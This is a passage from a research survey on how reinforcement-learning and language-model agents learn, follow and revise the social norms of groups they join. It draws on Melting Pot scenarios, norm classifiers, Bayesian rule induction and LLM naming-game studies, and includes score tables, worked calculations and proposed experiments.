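| Hosts | Reward-sharing visitor | Inequity-averse visitor | Norm-learning visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists, who clean and rarely eat | Eats | Holds back from eating | Eats if it learns from sanctions, cleans if it copies behaviour |
| Turn-takers, who alternate cleaning and eating | Cleans while the hosts eat | Cleans while the hosts eat | Cleans while the hosts eat, if it works out the pattern |
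| Suspicious reciprocators, who wait for others to clean | Cleans first | Waits, if averse to being behind | Waits, if it adopts the hosts' rule |

#### Altruists

Three visitors join four altruists, who keep the river clean whatever the visitors do. The whole group does best if the visitors eat the apples, which would otherwise go to waste. A reward-sharing agent needs only to notice that enough players are already cleaning to see that it should eat.

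Aversion to being ahead would disrupt this arrangement. Suppose each visitor earns $r$ per step and the hosts earn nothing. Each visitor's smoothed reward is then $40r$, which exceeds those of the other six players by an average of $\tfrac{4}{6}\times 40r \approx 26.7r$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about $1.33r$, more than the $r$ the visitor earns from eating. The visitor would do better to leave the apples alone, although the hosts would hardly eat them either.

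Whether a norm-learning agent responds correctly depends on what it treats as evidence. The hosts clean constantly, so an agent that copies behaviour will clean. But the hosts do not react to visitors who never clean, so an agent that learns from sanctions will conclude that eating is allowed. Copying is a realistic mistake, since the language-model newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' study picked up habits that nobody enforced.

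#### Turn-takers

Turn-taking hosts switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps in the 2021 version. A visitor can watch what the hosts are doing and do the opposite without learning their schedule. To learn the schedule, it has to watch a full cycle, which takes half of the 1,000-step episode. If it copies the hosts, all seven players will clean the river together and then leave it together.

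Leibo and colleagues included both starting orders because each can mislead a different kind of agent. If the hosts clean first, an agent that chooses its role once, from the opening steps, will eat for the rest of the episode. If the hosts eat first, an agent that gives up on cooperation at the first sign of free riding will never clean.

#### Suspicious reciprocators

In a scenario added in 2022, two focal agents join five bots called suspicious reciprocators. These bots start cleaning the river only when enough other players are cleaning, and then they prompt one another to continue. A focal agent that learns this rule perfectly will also wait, and the river will stay dirty. A reward-sharing agent has a reason to go first, because cleaning briefly could keep apples growing for the rest of the episode. But it can't tell from the opening steps that the bots would respond, so it would need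 to have met similar players in training.

The published description of this scenario is inconsistent. It says that at least three focal players must clean to get the hosts started, but the only focal players are the two visitors. If the threshold is three, the visitors might respond correctly and still not get the hosts started.

#### Scores with altruists and turn-takers

Each cell gives the 2021 scores of selfish visitors first and reward-sharing visitors second.

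| Hosts | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 91.5 / 380.3 | 330.6 / 290.7 | 280.5 / 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Turn-takers, cleaning first | 39.2 / 156.8 | 181.3 / 122.5 | 137.7 / 185.1 | 385.9 |
| Turn-takers, eating first | 28.8 / 113.6 | 126.0 / 90.1 | 93.9 / 159.3 | 225.6 |

Reward-sharing visitors earned more than selfish ones with A3C and V-MPO, but less with OPRE. It is surprising that reward sharing helped among altruists, where visitors only have to eat. The selfish populations never kept their own river clean, so they trained in an orchard with almost no apples, and this lack of practice may explain why they earned less with A3C and V-MPO. Even so, no population earned much more than half of what the exploiter did.

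These scores are not good evidence that any of the agents learned to take turns. Visitors earned 41% to 55% as much with the clean-first group as with the altruists. Turn-takers clean for half of the episode, so a visitor that never cleaned and ate whatever its hosts made available would earn about that much.

The lower scores with the eat-first group are not clear evidence of retaliation either, because those hosts clean during the last quarter of the episode, when little time is left to eat the apples that grow as a result. The exploiter's score fell by 42%, more than any other agent's.

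#### Scores with reciprocators

The scores from 2021 cover reciprocators as visitors, but not as hosts. One scenario had a single reciprocator that cleaned if at least one other player did, and another had two that each cleaned if at least two others did. Reward-sharing residents earned more than selfish ones in both scenarios with all three algorithms. With V-MPO, they earned 250.5 versus 65.8 in the first scenario and 271.7 versus 81.8 in the second, and outscored the exploiter in both.

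These agents already had a habit of cleaning, so they could trigger the reciprocators without recognising them. Even a population acting at random earned 42.0 in the second scenario, presumably because some members cleaned by accident. The result is evidence that reward sharing produces useful habits, but weaker evidence that reward-sharing agents can work out an unfamiliar rule.

### Matching colours in Pure Coordination

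In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, one focal agent joins seven bots that all collect the same colour. The conventional colour is different in each of three scenarios. Both players in a match earn the same reward, so selfish, reward-sharing, inequity-averse and norm-learning agents should all collect the same colour as the bots. The game therefore tests whether an agent can recognise a convention rather than whether it is willing to follow one.

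The information is easy to find because all the hosts share the same habit, so the agent can watch any of them, even though players look alike and are hard to track individually. The agent does not need anyone's rewards or sanctions. Each cell again gives the selfish score first and the reward-sharing score second.

| Partners | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training population | 4.4 / 3.9 | 4.5 / 4.2 | 4.1 / 3.0 | – |
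| Hosts collecting colour A | 2.7 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Hosts collecting colour B | 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Hosts collecting colour C | 1.6 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 0.8 | 3.2 |

Every population did much worse with these hosts than with its own members. Most scores were less than half the exploiter's, although all were above the 0.1 to 0.2 that random play earned. An agent can earn a partial score because the reward depends on the mix of colours a player carries. For example, an agent with two red items and one blue earns a third of a point when it meets a host with only blue.

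Reward-sharing agents scored lower than selfish ones in all nine comparisons. Both kinds of agent have reason to match, so the difference must come from what they learned. Sharing rewards makes matching harder to learn, because when two of the eight players match, the group earns 2 and every player trains on a reward of 0.25, whether or not it was part of the match. Rules that favour whoever zaps first may also have hurt reward-sharing agents here, as they may have in the prisoner's dilemma.

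A related game, *Rationalizable Coordination in the Matrix*, gives clearer evidence that agents bring their own convention with them. Matching is worth 1, 2 or 3 depending on the colour, and high training scores suggest that most populations settled on the colour worth 3. When the hosts also collected that colour, selfish visitors earned 5.6 to 6.0 and reward-sharing visitors 4.2 to 5.7, compared with 8.7 for the exploiter. When the hosts collected the colour worth 2, selfish visitors earned only 0.9 to 1.3 and reward-sharing visitors 0.4 to 0.6, although the exploiter earned 6.4. Most of the agents' apparent success at fitting in therefore came from meeting hosts who already followed the same convention.

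### Direct comparisons of the two motives

No known published study tests a norm-learning agent on Melting Pot's held-out scenarios or compares one directly with a reward-sharing, inequity-averse or social value orientation agent. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared CNM agents only with selfish agents trained by the same algorithm, and tested both among their training partners. Another of their experiments shows why a CNM agent would be hard to use as a visitor. They normally freeze the classifier after 50 million steps, but when they let it keep learning in *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, the group's return rose sharply at first and then fell.

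They suggest two possible causes. Agents that had begun to cooperate may still have received stray zaps, which taught the classifier to recommend punishing them. Or the classifier may have forgotten how to treat an offence once agents stopped committing it. A newcomer needs to keep learning in order to pick up its hosts' norm, but in this experiment continued learning undid the benefit of having a norm.

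*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* studies a situation closer to the newcomer's. Its agents learned norms quickly by watching experienced agents, and sustained those norms as agents joined and left the population. But the agents had a built-in motive to comply with whatever norms they inferred. The paper separates this motive from the problem of working out the norm. Sanctions can help with both, according to the paper, because they are evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. In Melting Pot, for example, an agent may fail to plant green because it has not noticed the convention or because it has no reason to follow it, and these failures need different remedies.

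*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) shows that prosocial agents can also need to learn a partner's standards. Its agents judge outcomes by a welfare function, a formula that combines both players' rewards into one score, and punish partners who depart from the highest-scoring choice. Suppose one option gives the players 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first, while one that values equality prefers the second. Each may mistake the other's choice for defection and punish it, even though both are trying to cooperate.

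The paper's adaptive agent accepts several welfare functions and checks for this kind of disagreement before it punishes anyone. If it finds one, it can draw another function from its set. With two equally likely functions and a partner that accepts only one of them, the chance that they still disagree after three draws is $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight. Separately trained players did significantly better together when at least one of them could adapt. This is good evidence for combining a concern for outcomes with an ability to learn what others accept, but only in two-player games.

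Li and colleagues provide the most direct test of learning an unfamiliar rule. Their newcomer's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\omega$$

where $\omega$ is 1 if the newcomer has just been sanctioned and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The newcomer therefore has a selfish reason to comply, with no separate motive to please the group or make it better off. The benchmark also records how long the other agents take to reach their goals and how much reward they earn, so it could show whether a newcomer gets in their way. Researchers could add a prosocial version of the newcomer without changing the 50 rules.

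### An experiment that would compare them

A fair comparison could start with the 2022 version of *Allelopathic Harvest*. Researchers would train selfish, reward-sharing, inequity-averse and norm-learning populations with the same algorithm, network size and number of steps. They would train each kind in two settings, one with only its own members and one with groups that plant different colours. These eight conditions would separate the effect of an agent's motive from that of its training partners. Ten runs per condition, the number Vinitsky and colleagues used in their cleaning game, would make it easier to tell real differences from chance.

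The norm-learning agent would need a design change to adapt with its weights frozen, under the same zero-shot conditions as the other agents. A classifier with memory, trained across many groups with different norms, could infer during an episode what the hosts punish.

Four red-preferring visitors would then join each of four host groups:

| Hosts plant | Hosts never zap | Hosts zap anyone who plants another colour |
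|---|---|---|
| Green | Tests learning from behaviour alone | Tests learning from behaviour and sanctions |
| Red | Shows what visitors do when taste and convention agree | Shows whether sanctions disrupt visitors who already comply |

An agent that follows conventions would plant green with the first pair of groups and red with the second. An agent with a fixed preference would plant red with all four groups, and a free rider would hardly plant at all. The researchers should therefore record what each visitor plants, whom it zaps, and the rewards of both visitors and hosts. They could then also tell whether a reward-sharing visitor with a low score had failed to adapt or had left berries for its hosts.

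The berry test cannot show which motive an agent is acting on, because planting green both follows the local custom and gives the group its best outcome. To separate the motives, a second test needs a custom with no direct benefit, such as the "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry in the taboo study by Köster and colleagues. If the hosts avoid the berry but rarely punish anyone for eating it, a reward-sharing visitor should eat it, since this raises the group's total reward. A norm-learning visitor should avoid the berry too, if it can learn the rule from so few punishments.

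Finally, the researchers could let all the visitors keep learning for a fixed number of episodes. Selfish agents would learn from their own rewards, prosocial agents would also need their hosts' rewards, and norm-learning agents would use their own rewards and the sanctions they witness. The researchers could then repeat this stage with the hosts' rewards hidden. This would test the main practical argument for learning norms, which is that strangers reveal their disapproval more readily than their rewards.

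## Do agents readjust when a group's expectations change?

The hosts in Melting Pot's convention tests keep the same custom throughout an episode, so a visitor that has worked it out can keep relying on it. Real groups change their expectations, as when an office stops shaking hands or a town comes to disapprove of smoking on its beach. An agent that joined before the change has to notice it, drop a habit that used to work and learn a new one.

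### Memory, further learning and retraining

An agent can adjust within an episode by using its memory, as the *Overcooked* agents did when they reassigned jobs after their partner changed halfway through. This takes just a few steps, but it works only for changes similar to those in the agent's training.

An agent that keeps learning can also adjust by updating its weights as it receives new rewards or sanctions. This could let it handle changes its designers didn't anticipate. But it usually takes a lot of experience, and new learning can overwrite old learning that the agent still needs.

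A designer can also retrain the agent. One Melting Pot Contest team rewarded its agents for planting red, and could have rewarded them for planting green instead if the custom had changed. The agents would then have fitted in again, but only because a person had noticed the change.

### When an outcome reward registers the change

A prosocial outcome reward has no term for what a group expects. If a group starts to disapprove of something harmless, an agent still learning from this reward gets the same reward as before until the change makes somebody better or worse off.

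*Allelopathic Harvest* shows how late that can be. Suppose a group with eight players who prefer red and eight who prefer green has an all-red field and begins to switch to green. With equal shares, a berry of either colour is worth 1.5 to the average player. If $g$ is the green share of the field, the ripening rule makes the field's output per step worth

$$0.91\,\big[(1-g)^2 + g^2\big]$$

The value is 0.91 for an all-red or all-green field, but only 0.45 for one that is half red and half green. Until half the field is green, each newly planted green bush lowers the group's reward, so a reward-sharing agent has a reason to replant it red. After that, it has a reason to help finish the switch. An agent that could foresee the others completing the switch would help from the start, because a quick transition wastes less reward.

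Sanctions can alert agents to a changed expectation earlier, but reward sharing makes the signal weaker and harder to interpret. In the taboo game of Köster and colleagues (2022), a punishment takes 35 points from the offender and gives the punisher 15, and a berry is worth 4. A selfish agent punished for eating a newly forbidden berry loses the value of 8.75 berries. A reward-sharing agent in a group of eight trains on the group's average reward, which falls by $(35-15)/8 = 2.5$ points with each punishment and rises by 0.5 with each berry, so the punishment offsets only five berries. The average falls by the same amount whichever player is punished, so the agent may find it hard to tell whether eating the berry led to the punishment.

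Outcome rewards have an advantage when circumstances change before opinions do. If pollution in *Clean Up* built up faster, two cleaners would no longer be enough and apples would become scarce. A reward-sharing agent would have a reason to start cleaning at once, while an agent that waits for the group's disapproval would keep eating until other players began to punish it.

All this assumes the agent is still learning. If its weights are frozen, it can react to a change only by recognising clues that mattered in training. An agent trained on outcomes has learned to look for clues about who will gain or lose, and a new way of greeting people may not be one of them.

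### Why the Classifier Norm Model stops learning

Norm-learning agents should do better when a group's expectations change, because people can start to punish something as soon as they come to dislike it. To benefit, an agent has to keep updating what it has learned about the group's norms. The Classifier Norm Model (CNM) does not do this, because Vinitsky and colleagues froze its classifier after 50 million steps in *Clean Up with Startup Problem* and after 100 million in *Allelopathic Harvest*. They chose these points by letting a classifier learn without a limit and noting when its accuracy, averaged over zaps and non-zaps, passed 0.9.

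Without the freeze, the group's return in the cleaning game rose early and then collapsed. The researchers could not establish the cause. They suspect that either stray zaps taught the classifier to recommend punishing cooperators, or the classifier suffered catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while training on new data.

The way the classifier trains may make stray zaps more harmful, although Vinitsky and colleagues did not test the idea. Because zaps and non-zaps carry equal total weight, the classifier will mark any scene in which agents zap more often than usual, however rare zaps become. Suppose agents now fire at only 1% of opportunities, but at 1.5% when a cooperator is standing near an apple. The ideal estimate for that scene is

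$$\frac{0.015/0.01}{0.015/0.01 + 0.985/0.99} \approx 0.60$$

which is a verdict to punish. Even a group that has almost stopped punishing will still have some scenes that the classifier labels as offences.

#### What freezing leaves open

Freezing the classifiers fixes what each agent treats as an offence, but the agents' policies keep learning, so agents can still drift towards punishing less or complying less. In the main experiments this drift was small, and the frozen classifiers remained fairly accurate until the end of training.

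The freeze also gives every agent a reason to keep enforcing the old norm. If a red-planting group in *Allelopathic Harvest* began to move to green, an agent would lose 0.4 each time it zapped a red planter but still gain 0.2 each time it zapped a green one, a difference of 0.6. In the cleaning game the difference is 3, the value of three apples. Agents might still change what they plant if the game's own rewards were large enough, but the bonus would discourage the change.

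Letting the classifier learn again would not be enough to track a new norm. Suppose nobody has zapped a green planter for a long time. Either the group no longer objects to green, or nobody has planted any. The agent should drop the norm in the first case and keep it in the second, but it can tell them apart only by seeing the group leave green planters alone. It will rarely see this in a group that obeys its norms, because few members plant green. Designers could prevent forgetting by mixing stored examples with new ones, but the stored examples would also preserve norms that the group had abandoned.

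Vinitsky and colleagues never changed a norm on purpose, so their test doesn't show whether CNM agents could adjust if a group switched from one norm to another.

### Inferring rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, agents instead hold beliefs about explicit rules and revise them after every action they observe. These revisions require no changes to a network's weights, so an agent can adjust within an episode.

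The agents play a norm-augmented Markov game. An ordinary Markov game consists of a state of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state, and the agents' rewards. The norm-augmented version adds a set of possible norms. Each norm is a function that takes what an agent has done so far and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it has not. Every agent assumes that the others mostly follow one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, and tries to work out which norms are in that set.

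The researchers built their game from parts of *Clean Up*, *Commons Harvest* and *Territory*, with a river to clean, orchards that can dry up and land that belongs to particular agents. Of the 68 candidate rules they listed, 31 are prohibitions, such as not stepping onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. The other 37 are obligations, most of which require an agent in a certain role to act when a condition is met. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when more than 30% of it is dirty.

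#### A small update

A learner starts out 5% confident in each rule. After seeing another agent take action $a$ in state $s$, it updates its confidence $P(\nu)$ in rule $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) = \frac{\Pr(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu)}{\Pr(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu) + \Pr(a\mid s,\text{no rule})\,(1-P(\nu))}$$

To estimate how likely each action is, the learner plans as if it were the other agent. It assumes that agents choose an action of value $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so better actions are more likely but not certain. The penalty for breaking a rule is 1, equal to the value of an apple.

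Suppose an agent is standing next to an apple on someone else's land, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. Without a rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. If a rule forbids taking it, both choices are worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 0.5.

If the agent leaves the apple, the learner's confidence in the rule rises from 5% to

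$$\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05 + 0.27\times0.95} \approx 9\%$$

If the agent takes the apple, the learner's confidence in a rule against taking such apples falls to about 3.5%. After ten agents in a row have left such an apple, the learner is 96% confident in the rule. In the main experiments, the learner follows a rule once its confidence reaches 95%, so it would leave these apples too.

The learner draws its conclusion from cases where an agent appears to pass up something it wants. It would learn little from watching an agent walk past an empty square, because the agent had no reason to step there.

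#### Newcomers

In each of the first experiment's 13 runs, one Bayesian learner joined three experienced agents who followed five rules. Within 300 steps the learner became confident of most of the rules, whereas agents that learn norms through ordinary reinforcement learning need millions of steps. The Bayesian learner has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a list of candidate rules and a working model of the world. It could never learn a rule missing from the list.

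The learner was fast, but it also adopted many false rules. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine imaginary ones. Some of the imaginary rules overlapped with real ones, since a river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty. Others came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

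The learner also missed a real rule. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the rule, so its confidence in the rule was only 0.4 after 300 steps.

#### Norms that last and norms that fade

In another experiment, six agents each lived for a fixed number of steps, and when one died, a newcomer with no knowledge of the rules took over its role. Three experienced agents supplied the original norms, and the experiment ran for three generations.

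The prohibition against overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations faded, and even a lifespan of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Everyone obeyed the prohibition, so a newcomer had five agents to learn from. Obligations depended on an agent's role, and each role had only two members, so a newcomer had only one. The agents in this experiment also resampled the rules they followed every ten steps, in proportion to their confidence in each. An agent might set out to clean the river and give up on the way because its next sample left that rule out, so others saw even fewer completed duties.

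These norms changed because agents failed to pass them on. No agent had decided that the river no longer needed cleaning, and the group would have been better off if the duty had survived. In another test, three learners that started with no norms developed shared ones by watching one another and trying out rules. Many of the rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. The researchers expect agents to settle on more useful norms if they choose more strategically which ones to obey.

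### Stable or adjustable

The researchers did not test how the learner reacts when a group drops a rule, but the same calculation can show how it would. Each time the learner sees an agent take a forbidden apple, the odds that the rule exists fall by about a third. After only ten examples of compliance, a single violation lowers its confidence from 96% to just under 95%, and it stops complying. After 100 examples, it would have to see 148 violations in a row before it stopped. Bayes' rule weighs old evidence as heavily as new, which makes sense if rules never change but makes a long-standing member slow to stop following a rule the group has dropped.

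Designers could instead have the learner assume that rules sometimes change. Suppose the learner assumes a 1% chance before each observation that the group has started afresh, in which case its confidence returns to 5%. Its confidence then levels off at about 99%, however long it watches the group comply, and two violations in a row bring that confidence below 95%.

This learner would keep up with a change, but it would also abandon a valid rule after seeing two offenders in a row. Seeing one more act of compliance would restore its belief in the rule, so the lapse might be brief. But if many members reasoned this way, they would see each other's lapses as violations, and a few offenders could end a norm that everybody still wanted. The longer memory protects the group from this but slows reform.

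Learning from sanctions could ease the trade-off. Whether a group punishes or ignores an offence is evidence of whether the rule still holds, but the Bayesian learner counts both cases as the same violation. A learner that distinguished them could drop a lapsed rule quickly without mistaking ordinary offences for a change in the rule.

Even then, new rules would be easier to notice than lapsed ones. An agent that keeps doing something newly forbidden is soon punished. Obeying a rule the group has dropped brings no punishment, so the agent has to see what happens to others who break it or risk breaking it itself.

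### Language models and the customs they observe

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested whether language-model agents adjust to the custom they observe. It gave agents different pre-written histories and had them divide ten units of a resource. When the history showed each group favouring its own members, agents favoured their own group. When it showed everyone splitting equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. When it showed their own group favouring the other, agents also favoured the other group.

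One model always split equally in live games, where its own even opening offers helped create an equal norm. When it was given a history of favouritism, it scored 5.6 for favouritism. The score was 5.0 when the history included only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it included only the model's own. The model evidently inferred the norm from other agents' choices, as an agent must when a group changes. But each history showed one consistent custom, so the agents did not have to choose between an old norm and a new one.

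Agents might also keep up with changing expectations by learning who sets the rules. The agent in *Normative Modules* learned which institution's rules its community enforced. If that institution announced a new rule, the agent could adopt it without inferring it from examples. This would help with laws and workplace policies, but less with customs that no one is in charge of.

### Minorities that overturn a convention

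The best-studied kind of norm change in groups of language models starts with a few members who refuse to conform. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents know only the rules and the results of their last few meetings, and their prompt tells them to maximise their own points. They have no prosocial reward or motive to please the group.

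The researchers started each group with everyone using the same one of two names. They then made some members always use the other name, and looked for the smallest number of such members that could convert the rest. Each model tended to favour one of the names when a group chose freely, so the table gives results for switches in both directions.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured name | Needed to overturn the other name |
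|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

An experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models predict 10% to 40%. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its groups left the less favoured name without any pressure. With too few committed members, a group settled into a mixture of the two names. The experiments used old models and only ten runs per condition (three for Llama 3), so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

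When change happened, it was fast. For every model except Llama 3, the threshold was the smallest minority that succeeded within 30 population rounds. In the team's later papers, a population round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent takes part in about two. By that measure, 30 rounds would be about 60 meetings per agent.

#### Changing too readily

The Claude result shows how little evidence it took. With five committed members in a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in 5 of every 23 meetings. Its memory holds five meetings, so at first it would typically contain one failure and four successes. While the other ordinary agents still use the old name, keeping that name earns on average

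$$\tfrac{18}{23}\times 100 - \tfrac{5}{23}\times 50 \approx 67$$

points per meeting, and switching to the new one loses about 17. The first agents to switch were therefore acting against their own interests. They may have done so because of a general tendency to change names after a failure. When the researchers examined Llama 3.1 agents with a single meeting in memory, those that had just failed to match switched to their partner's name about 97% of the time.

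A group like this adapts easily to a new convention, but a stubborn minority can also push the group into a convention that nobody else wants. The selfish agents needed no social motive to adjust, because they benefit from matching others. We can therefore conclude little from these results about norms that agents obey only to avoid disapproval, or about cases where the new convention benefits some members more than others.

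#### Thresholds in larger groups

Later studies found that a group has no single threshold for changing its conventions. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) combined language-model agents with a mathematical model of large populations. In groups running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change required a committed group of more than 63%. Some conventions changed without any pressure, while others could not be replaced by a particular rival, however large the committed group was.

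The researchers also had committed agents change which convention they promoted partway through. In one case with a Qwen model, a committed group making up 14% of the population briefly promoted a third convention, then switched to its real target. This succeeded, although promoting the target from the start required 17%. If the group had promoted the third convention for too long, the population would have settled on that one instead. Agents that respond to recent history can therefore settle on a convention that even the committed group did not want.

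The threshold also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using choice probabilities extracted from four language models. In networks where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest.

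The table gives the median thresholds for overturning the favoured convention, with committed agents placed at random.

| Model | Everyone can meet everyone | Each agent has four contacts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% |

Having fewer contacts made change easier for GPT-4o and Phi-4 and harder for Llama 3.1, but made little difference for QwQ. These results are not directly comparable with those from the groups of 24, because these simulations could run for up to 100,000 population rounds instead of 30. Groups with no convention took up to twelve times as long to agree on one when each agent had only four contacts.

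All three studies measure when a whole population changes its convention. An agent joining such a population might adopt the new convention much sooner or later than the others did, especially if it runs on a different model.

### Changing a norm midway

No known published study changes the norm that a group of language-model agents enforces and then measures how long a newcomer takes to follow the new one. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) comes close. Its groups discuss how much each member should contribute to a common pool, and at round 10 or round 20, when members have had time to form expectations and relationships, adversarial agents replace some of them. This tests whether a norm can survive disruption. An agent that kept to the existing norm would do well on this test, but keeping to it would be a fault if the group had good reason to change.

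Other benchmarks keep the norm fixed. *LoSoNA* (2026) notes that small groups' norms evolve, but it gives the agent one past conversation and requires a single reply that fits the group's hidden norm. Li and colleagues also keep each of NormGym's arbitrary rules unchanged while the newcomer learns it.

NormGym would be easy to adapt to test this. Researchers could change the rule halfway through the learning session and count how many steps the newcomer takes to revise its belief and how many violations it commits before then. They should test adding a prohibition separately from lifting one, because an agent that carries on as before is sanctioned only when a prohibition is added. They would also need to reconsider the newcomer's memory, which holds the last ten steps and a permanent record of every violation it has seen. After a change, that record would still list violations of the old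 rule, with no sign that they no longer counted.

Current models would probably struggle to detect that a group had dropped a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol held on to an imaginary rule while watching others break it without sanction, and a rule the group had just dropped would look the same. The newcomers Wynn and colleagues studied copied habits that nobody enforced. If a group dropped a rule but some members still followed it out of habit, such an agent might keep following it too, long after anyone cared.
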